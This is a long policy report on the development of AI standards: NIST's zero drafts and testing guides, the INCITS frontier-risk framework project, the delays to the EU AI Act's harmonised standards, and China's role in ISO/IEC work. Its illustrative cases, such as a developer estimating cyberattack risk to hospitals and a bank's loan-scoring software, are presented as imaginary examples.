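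One argument for putting the institutes' methods into ISO standards is that no single government can withdraw an International Standard. In the United States, a private organisation, ANSI, casts the vote. Unfinished projects have less protection. If governments recall their experts and a working group no longer has members from the required number of countries, usually five, the committee's secretariat has to issue another call for experts. If too few come forward, the project needs the management board's permission to continue.

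## American drafts for testing and for frontier AI risk

A committee can also save time by starting from a good draft. NIST, the American measurement agency, is trying this with its "zero drafts". Its staff write a proposed standard in public, take comments from anyone, and plan to hand the text to a standards body. INCITS, an American standards developer, has separately begun developing a framework for frontier AI risks, with support from an association of AI developers.

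### NIST's zero drafts

NIST announced the project in March 2025 in response to requests for AI standards to be written sooner and with help from more kinds of experts. Doing both is hard because each new participant brings more comments to settle. NIST hopes to do so by collecting the wider range of views before the formal procedure begins.

For each topic, NIST publishes an outline and then a full draft, which it revises as comments arrive. People can comment by email, and outside organisations can hold listening sessions for NIST staff. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz's slides from summer 2026, also lists NIST's AI consortium and a working group on standards coordination as sources of advice. Comments become part of the public record, and NIST asks people to disclose any use of AI assistants in preparing them.

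NIST offered four topics and chose two: documentation, and testing in a broad sense. It left out a map of AI terms and system designs, and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content. It has also written two guides to testing outside the zero drafts project:

| Text | Subject | Latest known stage | Plan to submit it to a standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft on documentation (NIST AI 300-1) | What to publish about AI models and data sets | Full draft, July 2026; comments closed on 16 September | Yes |
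| Zero draft on testing | Concepts and planning for tests | Outline, July 2025 | Yes |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests of language models | Draft, January 2026; comments closed on 31 March | None announced |
| NIST AI 200-2 | How an organisation can design its own tests | Draft, August 2026; comments closed on 6 October | None announced |

Neither zero draft appears to have reached a standards body. At the end of July 2026, NIST still described submission as a future step.

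### Templates for documentation

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides templates that a developer can fill in for each model or data set it describes to the public. An industry could add its own fields through a "profile". The wording of requirements and advice already follows ISO and IEC conventions. The requirements apply to the finished document, so an outsider could check it against the template. The paper gives only advice on how a company organises the work.

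The document also discusses conflicts between good qualities. For instance, detailed test results help a buyer decide whether a model suits a task, but they can also help someone who wants to misuse it.

The draft covers models and data sets but not whole AI systems. A chatbot's developer could therefore complete the template without describing the separate filter that blocks dangerous answers. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the center, an American civil liberties group, objected that many of AI's most significant risks arise from how components interact. The center wanted NIST to say clearly that future work would cover systems. NIST considers documentation practices for systems less mature and found too little literature to base a standard on. Waiting is reasonable for that reason, but safety often depends on the parts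 of a system that the draft leaves out.

### The outline on testing

The second zero draft is at an earlier stage. NIST released its outline on 29 July 2025, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), and was still working on the full text a year later.

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) uses "evaluation" as the broad term for judging whether something meets a set of criteria. Testing is a type of evaluation that follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. The outline also distinguishes verification, which checks something against a specification, from validation, which checks whether it suits an intended use.

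For example, the message-sorting software from the imaginary company Oakvale might miss only 1 urgent patient message in 200 on the agreed test data and so pass verification. It could still fail validation at a clinic where many patients write in a language that the test data did not include.

The outline contains no detailed test methods because NIST judged that the field was developing "too rapidly to allow for such standardization at this point". Leaving them out should keep the standard current for longer, but two laboratories following it could get different scores.

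The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, recommended separate guidance for general-purpose models in an appendix (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). It compared such a model with a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays. The program has one kind of input and a narrow range of outputs, so its possible failures are fairly clear in advance, but nobody can list everything that a general-purpose model might do. The Forum suggested that NIST base the guidance on emerging practices, including those in the Forum's own technical reports, and contribute the result to SC 42.

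### From NIST to SC 42

NIST plans to give each finished zero draft to INCITS/AI, the American mirror committee for SC 42, because it cannot submit drafts to SC 42 directly. If INCITS/AI proposes the draft as a new project and SC 42 accepts, the working group can change anything in the text. NIST expects to contribute heavily, but as "just one voice among many", and does not plan to maintain the document itself.

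A thorough draft could shorten the work in SC 42, because the group would start by correcting a text instead of agreeing on what should be in it. It would also reduce the risk of cancellation, since the 36-month limit starts only when a project enters the work programme. But preparing the draft takes time too. NIST needed 16 months from its announcement to the first full draft. If it handed that draft over in March 2027 and SC 42 then took 18 months to reach the approval stage, the two steps would take 42 months, not counting the proposal ballot, compared with the 36 months SC 42 allows for a project that starts from an outline.

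A second round could be faster, because NIST spent part of the first choosing topics and trying out the process. In 2026, Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI Standards and Guidelines Group, was still only hopeful, saying the team was excited to see "whether this process can speed up and broaden standards development".

Other countries may also hesitate to accept a text that American organisations have already settled among themselves. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the largest American business lobby, supported the zero drafts partly because it considered NIST's leadership "essential to maintaining U.S. leadership in AI". Delegates from other countries could take that as a reason to examine the drafts more closely.

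### CAISI and NIST AI 800-2

The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), wrote NIST AI 800-2, which goes into much more detail about testing. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI says the document is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI. CAISI drew on its experience of testing frontier models with American AI companies to write it.

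The draft has three parts. The first two, on choosing a benchmark and running it, are the main source of the best-practice document that the international network of institutes completed in July 2026. In the third, on analysing and reporting results, CAISI recommends that evaluators separately estimate two sources of variation in a score: the model answers differently each time, and the benchmark contains only a sample of possible questions. CAISI also asks evaluators to limit their claims to what the test can support, and suggests publishing transcripts. It has since published a report on statistical methods with another part of NIST, according to NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*.

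Unlike NIST with its zero drafts, CAISI did not plan to publish the comments on 800-2, so readers will find it harder to tell which changes came from AI companies. Some commenters published their own letters. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University argued that CAISI focused too much on accuracy and too little on reliability.

Suppose two AI agents each attempt 100 tasks several times, and both succeed in 70 per cent of attempts. The first always completes the same 70 tasks and fails the other 30. The second has a 70 per cent chance of success on every task. If they attempt each task five times, the first agent completes 70 tasks on all five attempts, while the second does so on only about 17. A company could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it could not predict when the second would fail.

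The Princeton researchers ran more than 500 tests on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. They recommended running each task several times, rewording instructions, and reporting how serious failures are as well as how many occur. Repeated runs would be easy to turn into a requirement, because an auditor could count them.

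CAISI's draft spread quickly outside the formal standards system. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the July best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still links to the initial public draft. The draft therefore influenced guidance from ten network members within six months, probably before CAISI had finished it. In that time, SC 42 could barely have held a proposal ballot and started work.

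CAISI also runs an initiative on standards for AI agents. NIST says it looks for gaps in existing standards and produces voluntary guidelines that industry can use when writing new ones. The initiative's aims include making agents secure and able to work with one another, and "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Other countries could object to the second aim even if they welcome the first.

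### The TEVV-Athlon

In August 2026, NIST released a draft with a different approach to testing, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2). It introduces a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. As in a decathlon, the system goes through several "events", which together with measuring "tools" produce data on the qualities the organisation wants to assess. If Oakvale wanted to know whether the software saves time without delaying urgent care, it might combine a benchmark, a week of trial use in a clinic and interviews with doctors.

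*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) recommends the draft to managers who rely on checklists. A tailored assessment is more likely to reveal problems that matter to a particular user, but it is less useful to a customer comparing two products, because their makers may have chosen different events to assess. Singapore's project on chatbot testing, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, is meant to make such comparisons easier, so the two kinds of document would complement each other.

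### INCITS 594202x, on the risks of frontier AI

None of NIST's four texts covers the whole process of managing severe risks from the most capable models. *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), published on 16 June by ANSI, the American national body, invited companies, universities, government agencies and civil society to help write a standard on that subject. The project, INCITS 594202x, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI", covers risks to public safety and security from the most advanced general-purpose systems, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It covers the process from identifying a risk onwards.

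ANSI did not name the project's proposer, but the Frontier Model Forum has been prominent from the start. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the project in ANSI's announcement and promised a standard that "keeps pace with the technology itself". ANSI also chose him to moderate a session about the project in Denver on 29 July, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. ANSI gave no timetable or draft, and the "202x" in the project's number is a placeholder for the publication year. The call for participants is the latest known step.

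A finished INCITS document would be an American standard. To make it international, the United States could propose it to SC 42 as a new project at any stage of drafting, or ask SC 42 to adopt the finished text. The same mirror committee would handle the proposal, and its chair, Rohit Israni, already supports the INCITS project. But ANSI has not announced a plan to take the project to SC 42.

SC 42 has also started work on a similar subject, through the preliminary item that James Gealy leads. According to Z/Yen, the item concerns the safety of AI models, systems and applications. That scope is much broader than the American project's and could include a hospital's scheduling tool as well as a frontier model. The item will become a project only if a formal proposal passes a ballot.

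Which project advances first could affect who shapes the result. The American draft would be one contribution among several if SC 42 turns its item into a full project first. But if INCITS finishes first, the United States could put a complete text to a vote, and other countries would find it harder to rewrite.

### Company frameworks and risk standards

Writers of a standard for frontier AI can draw on the safety frameworks that developers promised in Seoul and on older standards for managing risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the University of Oxford, compares the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with existing risk standards. These are mainly ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI.

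| Question | Companies' frameworks | Risk standards |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks should a company consider? | Mostly a fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | Any foreseeable risk, found through a systematic search |
| When must it act? | When a model reaches a capability threshold | When the risk exceeds criteria that the company has set and can explain |
| How does it measure the risk? | Mainly by testing the model, with early signs that trigger deeper tests | By several methods, leading to an estimate of likelihood and severity |
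| What happens after it adds safeguards? | Often a decision on whether to release the model | A check that the safeguards work, and a decision on the remaining risk |
| What part do outsiders play? | Some companies provide for outside testing | Consultation, but rarely outside testing |

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has to take specified precautions. Engineers can test for it before anyone has suffered harm. But the companies seldom explained why they had set a threshold where they did, or how likely harm would be once a model crossed it. Anthropic was among the clearest, saying it had loosely modelled its safety levels on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Even so, a reader could not tell whether the same level meant the same amount of risk in biology as in AI research.

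Under ISO 31000, a company sets criteria for risk and explains them, but the standard contains no test for dangerous abilities. It also starts from a system's purpose and setting, which a general-purpose model lacks. The term "risk evaluation" can mislead too, because ISO uses it to mean comparing a risk with the criteria for accepting it, while AI companies usually use "evaluation" to mean a test of the model, which is an earlier step.

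### One threshold, two methods

Suppose Harrow, an imaginary developer, worries that its next model could help criminals shut down a hospital's computers. Its safety framework sets the threshold at breaking into 5 of 20 simulated hospital networks. An easier test shows early signs of this ability, so Harrow runs the full test, and the model breaks into 7. The framework then requires filters against malicious requests, identity checks for some users and better protection against theft of the model. Harrow puts these in place and releases the model.

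The threshold prompted Harrow to act, but nobody can tell from it whether seven successes mean a hospital shutdown every month or one every century, or whether the safeguards are good enough.

With a risk standard, Harrow would first decide how much risk to accept. Say it allows at most one additional shutdown in 100 years. It then estimates the risk:

1. About 200 criminal groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack.
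2. Without it, 1 attempt in 1,000 would succeed, or 0.2 a year.
3. With full use of the model, 5 in 1,000 would succeed, or 1 a year. The model would therefore cause 0.8 additional shutdowns a year.
4. The safeguards stop 95 per cent of the groups from using it, which leaves 0.04 additional shutdowns a year, or one every 25 years.

That is four times Harrow's limit. The safeguards would have to stop almost 99 per cent of the groups before Harrow could release the model under its own criteria.

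The calculation's accuracy depends on its figures, and nobody knows how many groups would try. With 2,000 groups instead of 200, the model would cause one additional shutdown every two and a half years. Aviation can work with a limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight, because engineers have long records of how parts fail. Frontier AI has no such records, and criminals change their methods to get around safeguards.

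Even a rough estimate would help, because it shows which assumption matters most and lets others challenge it. Harrow could keep using its capability test to decide when to do a full analysis, and publish a range of estimates instead of one figure. An AI safety institute could measure how much the model raises the success rate and how often testers get past the safeguards. Police and intelligence agencies would know more about the number of attackers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which draws on aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing such work before the final training run, so that less remains at the end.

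The result also depends on what the model is compared with. The figure of 0.8 is a marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. If a competitor had already released an equally capable model with no safeguards, the criminals could use that one, and Harrow could put its own marginal risk at zero. Each developer could then justify a release by pointing to the last one, while the total risk grew. The Frontier Model Forum wants NIST's testing standard to explain how to assess marginal risk, including in comparison with other AI products. Ziosi and colleagues ask developers who use the concept to state their baseline. A standard could also require an estimate of the total risk.

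### Developers as authors of their own rules

AI developers have good reasons to take part in this work. They know the most capable models best, usually have access to them months before anyone else, and can revise a framework as soon as a test stops working. According to Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic and OpenAI produced the first frameworks in late 2023, with a primer from the research organisation METR, because ordinary risk management might not be adequate for the most severe risks. ISO and IEC had nothing comparable at the time. In Seoul, the companies also promised to contribute to international standards, so attending is not in itself a good reason to criticise them.

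The danger is industry capture, in which companies gain control over the rules they have to follow. This could happen without bad faith, because engineers naturally propose the methods they already use, as the Forum did when it recommended its own reports to NIST. If INCITS turned current practice into a standard, developers could comply without changing much, and unexplained thresholds would gain the authority of a consensus document.

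The content of an INCITS standard could matter a good deal outside the companies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) reported in August that three states had passed laws on frontier safety frameworks, and that the Trump administration was regularly preventing model releases on unspecified criteria. ARI wants the federal government to hold every large developer's framework to minimum standards. Legislators could easily take those minimums from an INCITS text, because it would be ready and companies would already accept it. Clear criteria would be better than unspecified ones, but if the INCITS text were weak, a law based on it could be weak too.

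INCITS has opened the project to universities and civil society, which is a safeguard against company capture if those groups can afford to keep attending. Nobody can yet show that companies have captured the project, because there is no public draft. Once a draft is public, the useful questions will be whether developers have to justify their thresholds, who checks their estimates, and whether marginal risk alone can justify a release.

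It would be fairest if developers supplied tests and evidence on how well safeguards perform, and people with no product to sell had at least an equal say in how much risk is acceptable. NIST's process of collecting public comments would suit decisions about acceptable risk better than a technical committee would, but NIST has not offered a zero draft on frontier risk.

### Measuring whether a standard works

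A good process does not guarantee a useful standard. NIST commissioned a study of how to tell whether a standard is useful, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026). Julia Lane, a professor emerita at New York University, found no formal or shared method for measuring how standards affect innovation and trust. She proposes a method but does not test it on a real standard.

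Lane starts with a "theory of change", a written account of how a standard is supposed to have its effect. For NIST's documentation draft, it might look like this:

| Step | Possible example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Experts and money | Hours and cost |
| Activities | Drafting and consultation | Comments, and who sent them |
| Outputs | A published standard | Date of publication |
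| Outcomes | Developers use the templates, and buyers choose more suitable models | Rate of use, and number of failed purchases |
| Goals | More innovation and justified trust in AI | New products, and harm from unsuitable models |

The hard part is showing that the standard caused the change. If fewer purchases failed after publication, the reason might be better models. Evaluators need figures from before the standard appeared and a comparison group, such as similar companies that did not use the templates. Choosing at random which companies use the templates would give the clearest answer, but such trials can be very expensive, and using existing data costs much less. Lane recommends a feasibility study first and wants the people affected to help decide what counts as success.

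An evaluation of a standard should also check whether the standard causes harm. For example, a government can use a technical standard to keep foreign products out of its market. The required documentation might also lead a small developer to release a model later, or not at all.

Lane's method could also test the claim that zero drafts speed up standards development. NIST could add the months it spent preparing its drafts to the time they spend in SC 42, then compare the total with the time similar projects spent there after starting from an outline. Two drafts are too few for a reliable answer, and SC 42 has not yet received either.

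## Europe's attempt to speed up the standards behind its AI Act

NIST can take its time over the zero drafts because no law depends on them, but the European Union's AI standards had a deadline. The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems and leaves most of the technical detail to standards, which two European organisations had to finish before the duties took effect. When the work fell behind, the organisations shortened their procedure in October 2025, and lawmakers postponed the duties in July 2026.

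### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and places light duties or none on most others. Its main requirements apply to high-risk systems, which could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Software that screens job applicants is one example. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. The Act does not set a minimum accuracy or a method for measuring it.

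Harmonised standards are meant to supply such details. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests them from the European standards organisations. Once a standard is ready, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Authorities must then presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements, or parts of them, that the standard covers. The Commission noted this limit on the "presumption of conformity" in its 2025 request for AI standards. A provider may ignore the standard but must then show in some other way that it complies with the law.

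CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, have national bodies from 34 countries as members. They set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. According to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*, more than 300 experts from 24 countries attended JTC 21's May 2025 meeting in Norway. Fewer people attended SC 42's meeting in Singapore a year later, although SC 42 has members from around the world.

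According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as "European Counsellors" but do not draft the standards. The Commission's AI Office, which belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, also tells the working groups whether their drafts meet the request. An institute therefore takes part regularly, but mainly to judge whether drafts fit the law.

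The request does not cover the Act's separate duties for general-purpose AI models. Developers of these models can rely on codes of practice, which do not give a presumption of conformity. JTC 21's standards matter for a frontier model mainly when a company builds it into a high-risk system, such as a chatbot that interviews job applicants.

### Why some ISO and IEC texts did not fit

JTC 21 can adopt an ISO/IEC text as a European standard, or develop one in parallel with SC 42. This saves drafting time but makes Europe dependent on SC 42's timetable. SC 42 had planned to publish ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating language systems, in October 2025. A month after that date, the two committees were still consulting on a committee draft, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce.

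Other ISO/IEC texts were unsuitable because of their content. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre soon after the Act's adoption, found that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects individuals from harm to their health, safety and fundamental rights.

A bank that builds its own software for scoring loan applications might find that the software rejects 300 creditworthy people a year, most of them immigrants with short credit histories. If the bank loses €200 in profit on each, the errors cost it €60,000 a year, while correcting the software would cost €250,000. A manager who considers only the bank's finances could reasonably decide not to correct it. Under the Act, the bank has to start from the harm to the 300 people, some of whom may lose the chance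 to buy a home, and from the possibility of discrimination.

The contrast is less sharp in practice. A bank's objectives normally include obeying the law and protecting its reputation, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment. But organisations that follow 42001 still set their own limits on risk. The Joint Research Centre wanted standards that cover the risks of a particular AI product from its conception until after its sale.

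A document also cannot support a presumption of conformity if it contains only guidance. ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risks, has this problem as well as the difference in aims.

The Joint Research Centre still saw value in some international work. It thought SC 42's planned classification of the information that makes an AI system transparent could be a solid foundation if it covered risks to individuals and society. Some controls in the ISO/IEC 27000 series on information security would also apply to AI. For quality management, however, JTC 21 wrote a new standard, EN 18286, even though ISO and IEC had published 42001 in 2023.

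The new standards may still contain few numerical limits. The Joint Research Centre accepted that JTC 21 might be unable to set an accuracy measure and threshold for every high-risk system. It asked instead for clear rules on how providers choose their own and what evidence they need to justify them.

### Missed deadlines

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law:

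| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The Union publishes the Act; the first high-risk duties are due to apply from August 2026 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC announce that the work will continue into 2026 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | The Commission issues a new request, with a deadline of August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedure |
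| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk duties |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286; a new law postpones the duties |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |

The two request deadlines come from *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), JTC 21's slides for national officials. Euronews (2025) gave August 2025 as the original date.

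The first deadline was unrealistic. It allowed 23 months for standards on ten subjects, while SC 42 had needed almost 40 months for ISO/IEC 42001 alone. Even if JTC 21 had met the second deadline, the standards would have arrived in the same month the duties were due to take effect, leaving companies no time to change their products and the Commission no time to check the texts.

By November 2025, two and a half years after the first request, the drafts were at very different stages, according to ETUC:

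| Subject | Lead | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | JTC 21 | Public enquiry open until 22 January 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | JTC 21 | Draft with the Commission for a preview before the enquiry |
| Risk management | JTC 21 | Working group considering requests to change the clause on the risk management process |
| Quality of data sets | JTC 21 | Working draft expected in December |
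| Bias | JTC 21 | Working draft expected in December |
| Logging (ISO/IEC 24970) | ISO and IEC | Three-month enquiry ballot due to open on 18 November |

### What CEN and CENELEC shortened

CEN and CENELEC had already cut their administrative processing times and assigned more staff to the work. In autumn 2025, their technical boards, which oversee all their committees, went further.

On 30 September, they stopped registering new JTC 21 projects unrelated to the Commission's request. A working group also has to deal with the enquiry comments on its requested standards before it can start anything else. These measures freed experts to work on the requested standards without changing the procedure for those standards.

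At a meeting on 14–16 October, the boards adopted two exceptional measures. Under the first, they asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) did not name the six drafts.

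As a second measure, the boards allowed JTC 21 to publish a draft directly after a positive public enquiry, without the formal vote on the final text that European standards normally go through. National bodies could still comment and vote during the enquiry, which remained open to everyone.

ISO also lets a committee skip the final ballot, but only when the draft needs no technical changes. The European measure is looser, because JTC 21 can leave the enquiry comments for the next version of the standard, which it is to start preparing right after publication. If a national body supports a draft but finds a mistake in one of its tests, the mistake might therefore still be published. The time saved could then be lost, because the Commission still has to check the standard and could refuse to cite it.

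### The objections

Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key people involved in the work opposed the decision to hand delayed drafts to selected experts. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and balanced speed against inclusiveness. JTC 21's chair then drew up a plan to implement the measures that took the experts' concerns into account.

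The small drafting group was probably a more serious change than the loss of the formal vote, because national bodies can still reject a draft at the enquiry. A working group normally settles the content itself, but under the new measure it could only comment on a nearly finished text. Choosing experts who are already active also tends to favour employers that can pay for many days of meetings. However, detailed requirements are hard to write in a very large group, and many JTC 21 members had never drafted a standard.

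People had complained about openness before the boards acted. In December 2024, someone preparing a report on AI standardisation put questions to the Commission, and later asked about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the backgrounds of JTC 21's experts, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Union's institutions. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in summer 2025. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, called on the Commission to improve transparency. Openness matters more here than for an ordinary voluntary standard, because the finished text helps to decide who has obeyed the law.

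### One standard in the Official Journal

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to support the Act (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, CEN-CENELEC, 2026). It contains requirements and guidance for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect when it was cited on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European consumer organisation ANEC, which helped write the standard, expected it to strengthen safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI (*First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, CEN-CENELEC, 2026).

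No second AI standard appears to have reached the Official Journal by early December 2026. CEN and CENELEC had wanted the main set available by the end of the year.

EN 18286 is weak evidence that the October measures worked. Its working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began, so the draft did not need a small group to finish it. It is unclear whether CEN and CENELEC skipped the formal vote. EN 18286, the first standard to arrive, also covers how a company organises its work, and ISO and IEC had already shown they could produce that kind of standard. Companies still need the planned standards on matters such as accuracy and bias to know how to test the systems themselves.

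### The new dates in the law

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a set of amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would have linked the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support. Companies would not have had to comply without technical guidance, but slow drafting of the standards would have delayed those duties. Companies represented in JTC 21 might therefore have had a reason to delay the drafting.

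Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied. Lawmakers listed late standards, late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities among their reasons for the change, so faster drafting of standards alone might not have kept the original dates.

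The postponement can have effects long after 2027. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply, it can generally keep selling that system without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could avoid requirements that would apply to a similar tool released a month later.

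Lawmakers also required the Commission to add AI requirements to the separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards for the relevant requirements until dedicated ones are ready. Lawmakers also want the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and other product laws. JTC 21's workload could therefore grow before it has finished the original request.

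When standards are late, the Commission can instead write "common specifications", technical rules that also give a presumption of conformity. But it should first consider whether the delay is due to technical complexity, according to the copy of the Act on Springlex (2024). This condition is sensible because officials would face the same technical problems as JTC 21. The 2026 regulation lists common specifications among the things that were late.

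### Procedure, disagreement and missing science

EN 18286 took about 41 months. The first 29 or so ran from the Commission's first request to the working group's agreement on a draft, and the enquiry, adoption and the Commission's check took the other 12. A formal vote lasts about two months, so skipping one would save only a small part of the total.

Some delays were procedural. ISO registered the enquiry draft on logging on 17 September 2025, but the ballot could not open until 18 November because of the time set aside for translation. SC 42's transparency standard, ISO/IEC 12792, was ready for publication but had "suffered important administrative delays", as ETUC put it. Better administration could shorten such waits without reducing anyone's say in the text.

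Disagreement probably caused more delay. The Joint Research Centre reported that experts often struggled to agree on which new projects the Act required and what each should cover. JTC 21 was still changing the scope of its two-part standard on trustworthiness in autumn 2025. Agreement was harder because, for the first 14 months, the experts were writing standards for an Act that the Union had not yet published. A small drafting group can settle on wording sooner, but countries that disagree with the wording can still object at the enquiry.

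In other areas, there was little established practice to write down. Adam Leon Smith, a convenor of SC 42's testing group, noted that the Commission was asking for standards where no state of the art existed. The Joint Research Centre also found that existing international standards did not cover many modern systems, including those based on generative AI. The lack of established practice may help explain why the drafts on data sets and bias were so late, though experts can also disagree about bias because they have different ideas of fairness.

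AI safety institutes could help with the technical part of that problem by developing tests for bias. But their joint exercises have concentrated on general-purpose models and agents, not on the recruitment and credit systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

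## China's growing share of the work in ISO and IEC

JTC 21 has adopted some European standards directly from SC 42. Chinese officials say their country led the work on one of them, ISO/IEC 5259-4 on data quality. China votes in SC 42 but does not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes (the Network). If the institutes want to turn a test method into an ISO standard, they have to take it to a committee in which China is a major contributor.

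### What the official figures count

On 24 November 2026, China's State Administration for Market Regulation, the ministry-level agency in charge of standards, published new figures on the country's AI work in ISO and IEC. According to *China Leads First Global Proposal for a Standard on Governing Generative AI* (Wang and Cao, 2026), a report for the state broadcaster CCTV, China leads 29 foundational AI standards on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness. Fifteen Chinese technical bodies lead another 49 for particular industries, such as manufacturing and city management. China has nearly 400 registered experts in this field.

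The officials did not say how many of the 78 standards were finished. The Chinese verb they used means to lead the development of something, and their own examples are at very different stages:

| Document | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5259-4 | Quality of data for machine learning | Published in July 2024 |
| First part of a series on predictive maintenance | AI that helps factories maintain equipment | Published |
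| Two standards on smart water systems | General management and data management | Published |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Risks of generative AI | Committee draft in May 2026 |
| Standard on AI models for running cities | City management | Approved as a project |

"Led" therefore covers everything from a new project to a published standard. Other countries can also help write a standard whose development China leads, as in the project on city management, which involves experts from 16 countries. The total of 78 comes from *China Leads Development of 78 International AI Standards* (Wang, 2026). *China Leads Development of 29 Foundational International AI Standards* (Fu, 2026) also gives a figure of 78, but it counts the Chinese national standards that China is translating into 12 languages.

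China has 155 expert registrations in SC 42, spread over all the working groups. The Chinese term refers to registrations, not people, so an expert who belongs to three groups probably counts three times. If SC 42 still has ten working groups, as it did in November 2024, China averages about 15 registrations per group.

### How China compares with other countries

Other countries do not seem to have published matching counts for AI, so nobody can work out China's share of the total. The closest comparisons cover ISO as a whole. In *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (2023), Sheehan and Feldgoise of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, report that China took part in 668 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2021, up from 465 in 2005. Only the United Kingdom and Germany took part in more. But China ran 69 committee secretariats, slightly fewer than in 2016,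 and ranked sixth, behind Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan.

Formal leadership in SC 42 also comes mostly from other countries. The secretariat and the chair are both American. In November 2024, nine of the 13 working group convenors came from countries that had signed the Seoul Declaration, which China had not signed, so at most four could have been Chinese.

China led the preparation and release of 285 international standards across all fields in 2025, according to Cheng (2026) in *Conversion rate of intl standards hits 88.9%*. However, *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023), by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, warns against using such counts to measure influence. The counts get attention because they are easy to collect, but influence depends more on technical skill. A single editor with a good draft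 can shape a standard more than a dozen registered experts who rarely comment.

### ISO/IEC 5259-4, on data quality

ISO/IEC 5259-4 describes how an organisation should manage the quality of the data it uses to train and evaluate machine learning systems. The organisation plans what quality it needs, evaluates and improves the data, and checks that the process works. The standard covers data from acquisition to disposal and gives particular attention to labelling. A company that trains software to read X-rays, for example, would decide how accurate its labels have to be, have people label the images, and correct the labels that are not accurate enough. The standard does not prescribe services, platforms or tools.

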